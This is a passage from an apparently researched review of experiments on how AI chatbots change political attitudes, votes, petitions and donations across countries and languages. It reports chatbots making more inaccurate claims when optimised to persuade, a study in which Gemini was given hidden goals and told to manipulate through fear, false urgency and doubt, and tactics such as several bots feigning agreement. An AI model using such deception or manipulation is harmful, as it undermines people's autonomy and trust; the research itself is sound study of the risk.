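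Participants moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, or 0.59 standard deviations. The chatbot's supposed nationality made no significant difference. Before the conversation, people had less faith in the supposedly Chinese model's good intentions and integrity (by 0.26 standard deviations), but thought it just as competent. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages in the debate disparaged the AI or its origin.

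Liu and colleagues tested whether two effects were practically equal, but with a generous margin of 0.28 standard deviations. That is about 5 points, or half of the whole effect, so a Chinese label could still reduce a model's effect by a few points. The topics also did not concern relations between the two countries, and the label might matter more in a debate about Taiwan.

No participant talked to a Chinese-made model, so the experiment didn't measure how persuasive those models are. It also had no sample in China, and it can't show how Chinese or Indian users would react to an American model, which is the more common situation for most of the world.

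Some facts about a source do reduce its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model persuaded Americans less after a warning that it was politically biased. Liu and colleagues suspect that Americans react with more immediate hostility to a domestic political opponent than to a foreign rival. The warning also resembles the disclosure of instructions in the British experiment, since both give people reason to think the model has an agenda.

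### Labels outside English

The label experiments described so far either took place in the United States and the United Kingdom or recruited participants online without comparing languages. Studies from elsewhere mostly measure how credible a text seems rather than whether it changes readers' minds.

In an online experiment in China in the spring of 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts were accurate and others repeated common myths. A random selection carried a red notice saying the text was AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but seems to have raised the credibility of false ones. If this holds up, a label meant to protect Chinese readers could mislead them.

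Older studies of automated journalism also hint at national differences. Readers in China and South Korea rated articles more highly when they were labeled as machine-written, while readers in the United States and the Netherlands rated them lower. The technology and the texts have changed since then, so these studies are little more than a reason to repeat the persuasion experiments in other languages.

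### Does influence depend on being mistaken for a person?

Seeming human does not generally make people trust a model more. Nearly all the British participants knew they were talking to a machine, and it still shifted their views by about 13 points. Harari's secret bot would be almost as persuasive if it had to disclose that it was a bot, at least to people who had already agreed to talk to it.

That last condition matters because, as Simon argues, getting people's attention is difficult. People may be more willing to answer someone who seems to be a neighbour than to answer a campaign's chatbot. A disguise could therefore increase a bot's influence by getting it more conversations, even if it doesn't make each conversation more persuasive.

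A propagandist who uses a model to write messages may not need to disguise their source. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked readers of unlabelled political messages who had probably written them. Of those who had read a model's message, 94.4% thought the author was human, almost the same share as among those who had read a person's message.

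A human disguise can also hide a chatbot's purpose. The fake students and journalists in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues had an innocent reason to talk, and participants thought them more neutral than the AI. They may have been persuasive more because they seemed neutral than because they seemed human. To test this, researchers could describe the same chatbot as either a person or an AI, and as either a campaigner or someone with no stake in the issue. If people resist human and AI campaigners equally, laws that make bots disclose their purpose would protect people better than laws that only make them disclose that they are AI.

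## Is it fluency or information that persuades?

People who know they are talking to a machine still change their minds, so a chatbot's influence must come mainly from what it writes. Its writing is fluent and full of facts, or of statements that look like facts. Whether the fluency or the information persuades people matters for languages other than English, because a model can write good Finnish or Hindi without knowing much about local issues.

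Researchers have tried to find out what makes language models persuasive by changing a model's size, training, instructions or speed. Nearly all of these experiments were in English, with participants in the United Kingdom or the United States.

### Why bigger models stopped helping much

In 2024, people in the AI industry were warning that future models could be far more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether size alone would make them so. In the study, 24 models wrote arguments of about 200 words on ten American political issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest probably had more than 300 billion. Nearly 26,000 Americans, all native English speakers, read one argument or none and then gave their opinion on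 the issue.

A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so going from 7 to 70 billion parameters helped as much as going from 70 to 700 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, a small Chinese model, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at why larger models did better. They gave each message one point for mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar, one for staying on topic, and one for arguing for the side it was assigned. Models that averaged 2 or less seemed not to persuade anyone, and nearly all the gain in persuasiveness came between 2.5 and 3. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Message length, readability and the amount of emotional or moral language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

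This suggests that persuasion requires some fluency, but it is still largely unclear how much. The score combines fluency with relevance, so a fluent argument for the wrong side would also have failed. The grammar only had to be mostly correct, so a wrong Finnish case ending of the kind that several models missed would not have lowered the score. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that they did not assign the scores at random, so some other weakness of small models may explain both their low scores and their failure to persuade.

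The leading models already had perfect scores in 2024. If larger models only made text more coherent and relevant, there was little left to gain from making them even larger, at least in short written messages. Conversations might be different, because a model can answer objections.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this in three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political positions. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

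The researchers then measured how different changes to the chatbot affected its persuasiveness. Several involved post-training, the further training that teaches a model to converse and follow instructions.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training, with the same post-training | +1.8 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 |
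| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies, openly available models | +2.3 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations, openly available models | +0.3 (may be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The method of choosing among replies uses a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies each time and sends the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a model of 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign without much money could get results close to those of a leading company's model.

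Personalisation had surprisingly little effect on persuasion, given how much people have worried about it. The chatbots received participants' opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics, but no method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point.

The models in the experiment wrote fluent English whether they told stories, appealed to people's moral values or listed evidence, but their persuasiveness varied with which of these they were told to do. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models given the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction. These techniques may still work when humans use them, since people may find empathy from a machine less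 convincing.

To test whether information explained the differences, the researchers counted fact-checkable claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.77, though with only eight sets of instructions, the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

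These figures may partly reflect other influences, because researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. Telling a model to use evidence probably also makes it sound more certain and better organised, and readers may respond to that too.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of all claims as accurate. However, instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

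The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points if they disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

This doesn't mean that lies persuade better than facts. In one test, telling a model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about how persuasive a model would be if it lied much more. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, offers a simpler explanation. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. Consistent with this, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use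 facts and fewer than 10 without that instruction.

Participants did not seem to notice when claims were inaccurate. In the later experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also made people feel they had learned something as often as accurate ones did. People don't seem to filter out falsehoods during the conversation, so Stafford's hope that truth has a long-run advantage depends on what they hear or look up afterwards.

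### AI against expert persuaders

If the amount of information matters, AI should have an advantage over even very good human persuaders, because no person can recall and type facts as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the three on political attitudes, they told the models to use facts and evidence, which was the instruction that had worked best in 2025. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

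The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They found talented amateurs through a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters vote on which issues to argue and paid them for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each of the three groups won £1,000.

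| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, even the best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average, so AI's lead did not come from a few weak humans lowering the human averages. Of the participants who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different human groups.

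The contest favored the model in some ways. It was entirely typed, whereas canvassers usually work face to face. Nobody could paste in prepared passages, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A friend or family doctor might also have done better than any of these strangers. Still, people use chatbots through typed conversation, and campaigns increasingly reach voters that way too.

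The debaters and the ordinary participants were all fluent in English, so fluency can't explain why the debaters were more persuasive. It probably can't explain why AI was more persuasive than both groups either.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap from both sides. First, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the participant, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, or only 1.6 more per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

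In the second attempt, the researchers reduced the AI's throughput, the amount of text it produces in a given time. They made it write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long as the debaters did before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Gap to unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | none |
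| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 |

(The figure of 5 claims follows from the increase after coaching: if 1.6 more claims was a rise of 54%, the debaters went from about 3 to between 4 and 5.)

The restricted AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), although it was the same kind of model with the same command of English. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by six or seven points. They rated it 7.5 points more human-like, even though it was less persuasive.

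This is strong evidence that AI's advantage over experts depends on how much it can write and how fast, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because the restriction changed several things at once. The restricted AI also had less room to explain its claims, and participants had to wait a minute and a half for a short reply. Testing one AI that sends short messages instantly and another that sends long messages slowly would at least separate the effects of length and speed.

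To support the information account, the researchers show that the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive impact across conditions. This result rests on only 13 averages, four of them from human groups. A line through so few points can fit well even if the real cause is something that rises with the number of claims, such as the number of words. When the researchers compared the two directly, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. The number of accurate claims alone explained less of the variation (75%) than the number of all claims.

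The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as restricted AI and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Restricted AI made between two and three times as many claims as the debaters, so if persuasion rose with claims at the same rate, it should have beaten them by three or four points. It didn't, although message length and waiting times were similar. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or responded more closely to what participants said. A claim in a 55-word message may also have little effect without an explanation.

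It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last reason is right, a model would only need to look well informed, and irrelevant facts might work nearly as well as relevant ones.

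Confident wording does not seem to explain AI's lead over human persuaders. Earlier research had linked AI's success to strong expressions of certainty, but in these experiments AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, and also fewer cautious ones. Adjusting for both did not reduce its lead.

### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to keep the fluency and remove the facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with 1,290 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was fake. GPT-4 argued against the theory in a short conversation, and its instructions varied between groups.

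| Instructions to the AI | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible while still being persuasive | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

When GPT-4 used no facts, it still said that the theory was false and built rapport just as well. It told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. This fluent and considerate version had only about a third of the usual effect. Even that may be an overestimate, because this experiment had no control group. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points even among people who talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject.

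Costello and colleagues point out that their instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and precise details. It also ruled out reasoning, so the result shows that content matters but not which part of it. They cite similar evidence from experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive.

The amount of information may still matter, despite the result for short replies. Those conversations had half as many words and a third fewer claims (about 18 instead of 26), but belief fell at least as much. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may need the right evidence rather than a lot of it. However, their comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points. Judging by the experiments with debaters, removing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by less than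 two points, a difference these comparisons would probably have missed. The "short" replies were also several times as long as the debaters'.

Rebutting a conspiracy theory may take less information than arguing about a policy, since the theory often rests on a few specific mistakes. For example, someone may believe that the moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave, and it is enough to explain that a rod runs along the flag's top edge. No single fact settles whether the government should raise a tax. In a second experiment with GPT-5.2, one message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

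### The same facts can persuade less

Whether information persuades also depends on how willing people are to accept it. In the British experiment on disclosure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same instruction to argue with facts and gave every participant the same chatbot. Its effect fell by half when people could read its instructions beforehand. Those participants reported arguing back more in their minds and finding the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the others.

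The experiment also allows a rough comparison with earlier models. Its chatbot ran on GPT-5.6, a much more capable model than those of early 2025, and moved people by 12.6 points without a label. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already averaged 11.8. The newer experiment's shorter conversations may have reduced the effect, but the researchers also chose 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. Still, models' effect on attitudes seems to have grown much more slowly over this period than their ability at many other tasks.

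### Changing minds and getting people to act

The case that information is what persuades people is weaker when the goal is to get them to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Talking with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

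The instruction to give facts about the issue again worked well on attitudes. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. But it was no better at getting signatures, which rose by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the mix. Attitudes changed more in conditions where people felt they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between perceived learning and signing was −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero.

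In the second experiment, the chatbots used eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points. All eight worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points, so the choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation at all.

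One likely reason for the difference is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters don't need evidence that child poverty is bad, but they may need a push to fill in a form. A model can give that push without knowing much about the issue. Fluency alone may therefore be closer to enough for mobilising supporters than for winning over opponents, which would matter in languages where a model writes well but knows little about local politics.

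AI's lead over professionals did extend to one kind of action, donating to charity. In the last experiment of the contest with human experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for this charity in earlier years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence on average compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

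Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but these facts may not explain its success. Participants rated it above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal. The largest difference was in how much it had helped them plan their donation. Participants who were convinced may simply have rated their partner highly on everything. The sums were also very small, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just received.

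### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone from the contest again. Among the 2,782 people from the attitude experiments who took part again, a median of ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new £1 bonus.

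AI kept 14% of its persuasive effect over time, while slower human persuaders kept 5% of theirs. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster if people adopted them without much thought, so AI's effect should have faded faster than humans' if its long, instant messages had merely overwhelmed participants. With effects this small, the comparison is too uncertain to settle the question.

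The effects of other conversations have lasted longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Costello and colleagues report that in their earlier research on conspiracy theories, the effect was substantially unchanged after two months. Someone who learns why the flag seemed to wave on the moon may have no reason to change their mind back, whereas on a political question people keep hearing from the other side. A campaign would probably need repeated conversations to maintain its effect on opinions, but none of these experiments tested whether repetition works.

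### Where fluency could still matter

The English evidence suggests that information explains better than fluency why some persuaders change more minds than others. But every persuader except the weakest models of 2024 wrote English well, so persuasion may still require fluency, even if fluency alone is not enough.

A model could be less persuasive in a language it handles poorly because readers might not follow its argument, or might follow it but take the clumsy wording as a sign that the source is unreliable. They might also lose patience and end the conversation before the model has made most of its claims. Fluency and information are not entirely separate, since a model needs some fluency to get its information across.

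None of these experiments varied the quality of the writing while keeping the claims the same. A researcher could do this by preparing arguments with many claims and arguments with few, each in both natural and slightly awkward Finnish. If awkward wording made no difference as long as people understood it, a model would only need to write understandable Finnish, and beyond that its persuasiveness would depend on the information it gave. If awkward wording weakened every claim, a model would keep getting more persuasive as its Finnish improved well beyond that point.

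## Does persuasion carry over to other countries and languages?

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in at least one language other than English. Before Poland's 2025 presidential election, short conversations in Polish changed voters' intentions more than similar conversations in English had changed American voters' intentions the year before. It is hard to tell whether language contributed to this difference, because experiments in different countries also differ in their candidates, topics, models and participants. Papers on persuasion also don't always report which language people used.

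### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

The Polish conversations were part of a larger project. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had chatbots campaign before three national elections, with 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The procedure was much the same each time:

1. Participants rated which of the two leading candidates they preferred, from 0 to 100, and how likely they were to vote. They also said whom they would vote for if the election were that day.
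2. They picked the issue that mattered most to them, such as the economy or abortion, and wrote down why. (Half of the Americans picked a personal quality, such as integrity, instead.)
3. A computer chose at random which candidate the chatbot would support. The chatbot usually received the participant's answers, and then the two exchanged a few rounds of messages.
4. Participants answered the original questions again.

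The chatbots in Poland wrote in Polish, although their instructions seem to have been in English. The article's supplement gives examples of their messages in translation. The Canadian examples appear in English with no note about translation, so those conversations were probably in English, although some may have been in French.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that American participants moved two or three points towards the chatbot's candidate. That is small compared with chatbots' effects on policy issues, but political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points, according to a referee in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published exchange between the researchers and their peer reviewers.

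The gap also appears in how people said they would vote. These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in the share who would vote for the candidate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
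| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

This comparison adds together the effects of two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates. Among Canadians whose chatbot argued for Carney, the share who would vote for him rose by 5.0 points during the conversation. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from people who moved away from Carney after a chatbot argued for Poilievre. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from the British experiments, where the control group talked about something unrelated.

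After 41 days, 34% of the American effect remained, or at most one point on the preference scale. Lin and colleagues describe this follow-up only for the American participants, so it does not show whether the larger effects in Canada and Poland lasted.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the article's supplement, the researchers told American participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, and revealed its real purpose only afterwards. A British chatbot lost about half of its effect when people could read its instructions beforehand, so a campaign's chatbot might be less persuasive than these if voters knew from the start whose side it was on.

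### Why Americans were harder to persuade

Language is a poor explanation for the gap. Canadians, who probably chatted in English, changed their voting intentions about as much as Poles did.

Effects differed even more within the United States. Shortly before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 501 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. This was several times the effect on the US presidential race, although both experiments were presumably in the same language.

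*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggests that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation well, since few people can have followed the debate on psychedelics as closely as they followed the candidates.

The Canadian and Polish results fit less well with the idea that chatbots help unfamiliar candidates most. In both countries, the estimated effect was lower for the political newcomer than for the more established opponent. Carney, a former central banker, was running for office for the first time, and Nawrocki, a historian, had never held elected office. The intervals overlap so much that this order may be due to chance, and even the established candidates were probably less familiar to voters than Trump was.

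A referee wondered whether the number of parties might matter. In a race with several candidates, people can switch to a front-runner without crossing to the other side of politics. One Polish participant seems to have favoured Grzegorz Braun, a far-right candidate. The chatbot argued that Braun might say similar things about immigration, but that Nawrocki had the support to act on them. Switching from Braun to Nawrocki is surely easier than switching from Trump to Harris. Supporters of smaller parties may also have weaker feelings about the two leading candidates, which would make their ratings easier to change.

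The models differed too. The Canadian and Polish experiments took place about half a year after the American one and used several models, including some from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the British experiments, an updated version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than its predecessor, so newer models could account for part of the gap.

The closest comparison between English and Polish in these experiments is between Canada and Poland. The two Canadian estimates average 9.1 points and the two Polish ones 7.9. The intervals are wide enough that the estimates for a Canadian and a Polish candidate would have to differ by about five or six points to be distinguishable from chance. Chatbots could therefore be noticeably more or less persuasive in Polish than in English without these experiments detecting it.

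### What the chatbots wrote

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts. One Canadian chatbot then compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and the economy to a garden that needs a skilled gardener. The researchers report that chatbots were significantly less persuasive without facts.

The results for voting intentions are less consistent. The share of Canadians who would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when his chatbot could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. Banning facts made no significant difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Each Polish chatbot talked to only about 250 to 290 people under each set of instructions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

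One referee also thought the instructions banned too much. They forbade critical thinking and reasoned argument as well as facts, much like the instructions in the experiment on conspiracy theories. The result is good evidence that content matters in Canada and Poland too, but weak evidence that facts in particular are what matters.

Other Polish chatbots, which gave generic arguments and had to ignore what participants told them about their views, were about as persuasive as the usual ones. Someone who wants to influence Polish voters may therefore not need to know much about each voter, though knowledge of Polish politics would still help. The models seem to have had that knowledge. In one message, a chatbot praised Trzaskowski's record on transport and education as mayor of Warsaw and brought up a housing controversy involving Nawrocki.

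Vargiu and Nai report that, across countries and models, chatbots made substantially more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts. The imbalance is therefore not limited to English or to arguments about Trump. Vargiu and Nai suspect that it reflects an imbalance in the models' knowledge.

Effects on turnout carried over less well. In the United States, chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting by about two points among supporters of the candidate they promoted. In Canada, they had no significant effect overall. In Poland, only the chatbot promoting Trzaskowski had a significant effect, of 4.4 points. Most participants in all three countries had already said they were certain or nearly certain to vote, which left little room for an increase.

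### Manipulation in Britain, the United States and India

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the chatbot had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side.

The researchers measured propensity and efficacy, which people often confuse. Propensity is how often a model tries to manipulate people, and efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards. A model can try to manipulate someone and fail, or persuade them with ordinary arguments.

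To separate the two, the researchers gave the chatbots the same hidden goal but different instructions. They explicitly told some to use manipulative techniques and told others not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. Another group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

A model judge then checked the chatbots' replies on public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Its labels matched experts' on about 95% of clear cases, but matched ordinary raters' on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set, so its counts are approximate.

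The table shows the results for public policy, with the three countries combined. (The percentages follow from the numbers of participants that Akbulut and colleagues report.)

| | Information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative technique | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Initial opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Others whose view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
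| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The chatbot instructed to manipulate did so more than three times as often, but it was barely more effective. The small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Some techniques may backfire. People changed their beliefs less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might, for instance, have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

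Efficacy also varied with the subject. Chatbots had the largest advantage over the cards in finance, where the odds that people would switch to the other investment roughly tripled. Their advantage was smallest in health, where the chatbot without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stilted on health, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. But the cards were also unusually effective in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users.

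### How India differed

The Indian conversations were probably in English. Akbulut and colleagues do not state the language, but all the Indian materials appear in English, including the arguments about farm subsidies and the petition text.

On health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen a belief they already held. But they were more likely to make a commitment, such as agreeing to sign a petition, asking to consult a health adviser or giving up part of their bonus. Whether Indians appear harder to influence might therefore depend on whether a study measures beliefs or commitments.

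India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two Western countries differed from each other in only 5 of 12. (The article's text gives slightly different numbers for this last comparison than its own table.)

However, these comparisons combine all the participants in each country, apparently including those who read the cards and never talked to a chatbot. Indians may simply have been more willing to sign or donate after reading anything. For example, if 25% of Indians and 15% of Britons donated after talking to a chatbot, and 20% and 10% did so after reading the cards, the chatbot's effect would be five percentage points in both countries, even though Indians donated more often. Akbulut and colleagues are right that results from one country may not hold in another, but their comparison doesn't show that the AI was any more or less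 effective in India.

Other differences add to the problem. Britons discussed private schools and high-speed rail, while Indians discussed farm subsidies and the rights of delivery workers. The policy bonus was £3 in Britain and ₹180 in India, about half as much at the exchange rate, though it may buy more there. People also counted as having strengthened their belief only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who avoid extreme answers would rarely meet this threshold, even if they had become more certain.

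The Indian results are therefore better evidence about persuasion in another country than in another language. They also may not apply to most Indians, because people who do paid online tasks in English probably have different education and experience with AI than people who would chat with a model in Hindi or Tamil.

### A second chatbot in Japan

Most persuasion experiments involve one person and one chatbot. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) added a second chatbot that pretended it was also being persuaded. Its 480 participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, so the conversations were presumably in Japanese.

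In every group, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 encouraged people to eat more healthily. One group of 120 talked to it alone. In the other three groups, a chatbot called Yuu joined the conversation and at first raised doubts or objections:

- In one group, Yuu chatted with the participant about everyday habits beforehand and accepted the advice in the third of five rounds.
- In another, Yuu also accepted the advice in the third round, but there was no chat beforehand.
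- In the remaining group, Yuu chatted with the participant beforehand but never accepted the advice.

Participants changed their attitudes more when Yuu accepted the advice than when Yuu resisted it, and most when they had chatted with Yuu first. They became more receptive at the moment Yuu accepted the advice. The interface introduced Yuu as a "dialogue agent", so participants seem to have followed the example of something they had reason to think was a machine. An operator could use this by having several bots agree with one another, without claiming that any of them is human.

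The study had no comparison group in another country, so we can't tell whether a Japanese preference for harmony explains the result. Sasaki and Inaba cite earlier experiments in which people conformed to robots in some settings but not others, so the setting may matter more than the country.

The procedure may also have increased the effect. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether the agent had accepted someone's advice and had to pass a test on this. This drew their attention to the behaviour that was supposed to influence them. Healthy eating is also easy to promote, because hardly anyone is against it.

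### Charity advertisements in English and Spanish

Poor writing in a second language might make a model less persuasive, and one study provides a limited test of this. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs for Persuasive Co-Writing*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked bilingual people to write advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund with an AI assistant. They tested the advertisements on 720 readers, all living in the United States. Native English speakers read English advertisements and native Spanish speakers read Spanish ones. Each reader received £1.50 and decided how much of it to give to the charity.

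The assistant was a small version of Llama 3.1. On standard tests, it was clearly worse in Spanish than in English at following instructions and at a persuasive-dialogue task, but about equally good at paraphrasing. Other advertisements came from people without an assistant or from the model alone. Some English speakers read only the charity's mission statement.

Readers gave £0.72 on average, and the amount hardly depended on who or what had written the text. In both languages, advertisements by the model alone raised about as much as those by people. Weaker Spanish could still make an advertisement less persuasive. The English advertisements raised no more than the plain mission statement, and there was no such comparison in Spanish, so the Spanish advertisements may have had little effect for bad Spanish to reduce.

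The language groups did differ in how they responded to suspected AI. Spanish-speaking women who thought a model had written their advertisement gave £0.73 on average, and 23% of them gave nothing. Those who thought a person had written it gave £0.94 on average, and 6% gave nothing. English speakers showed no such difference.

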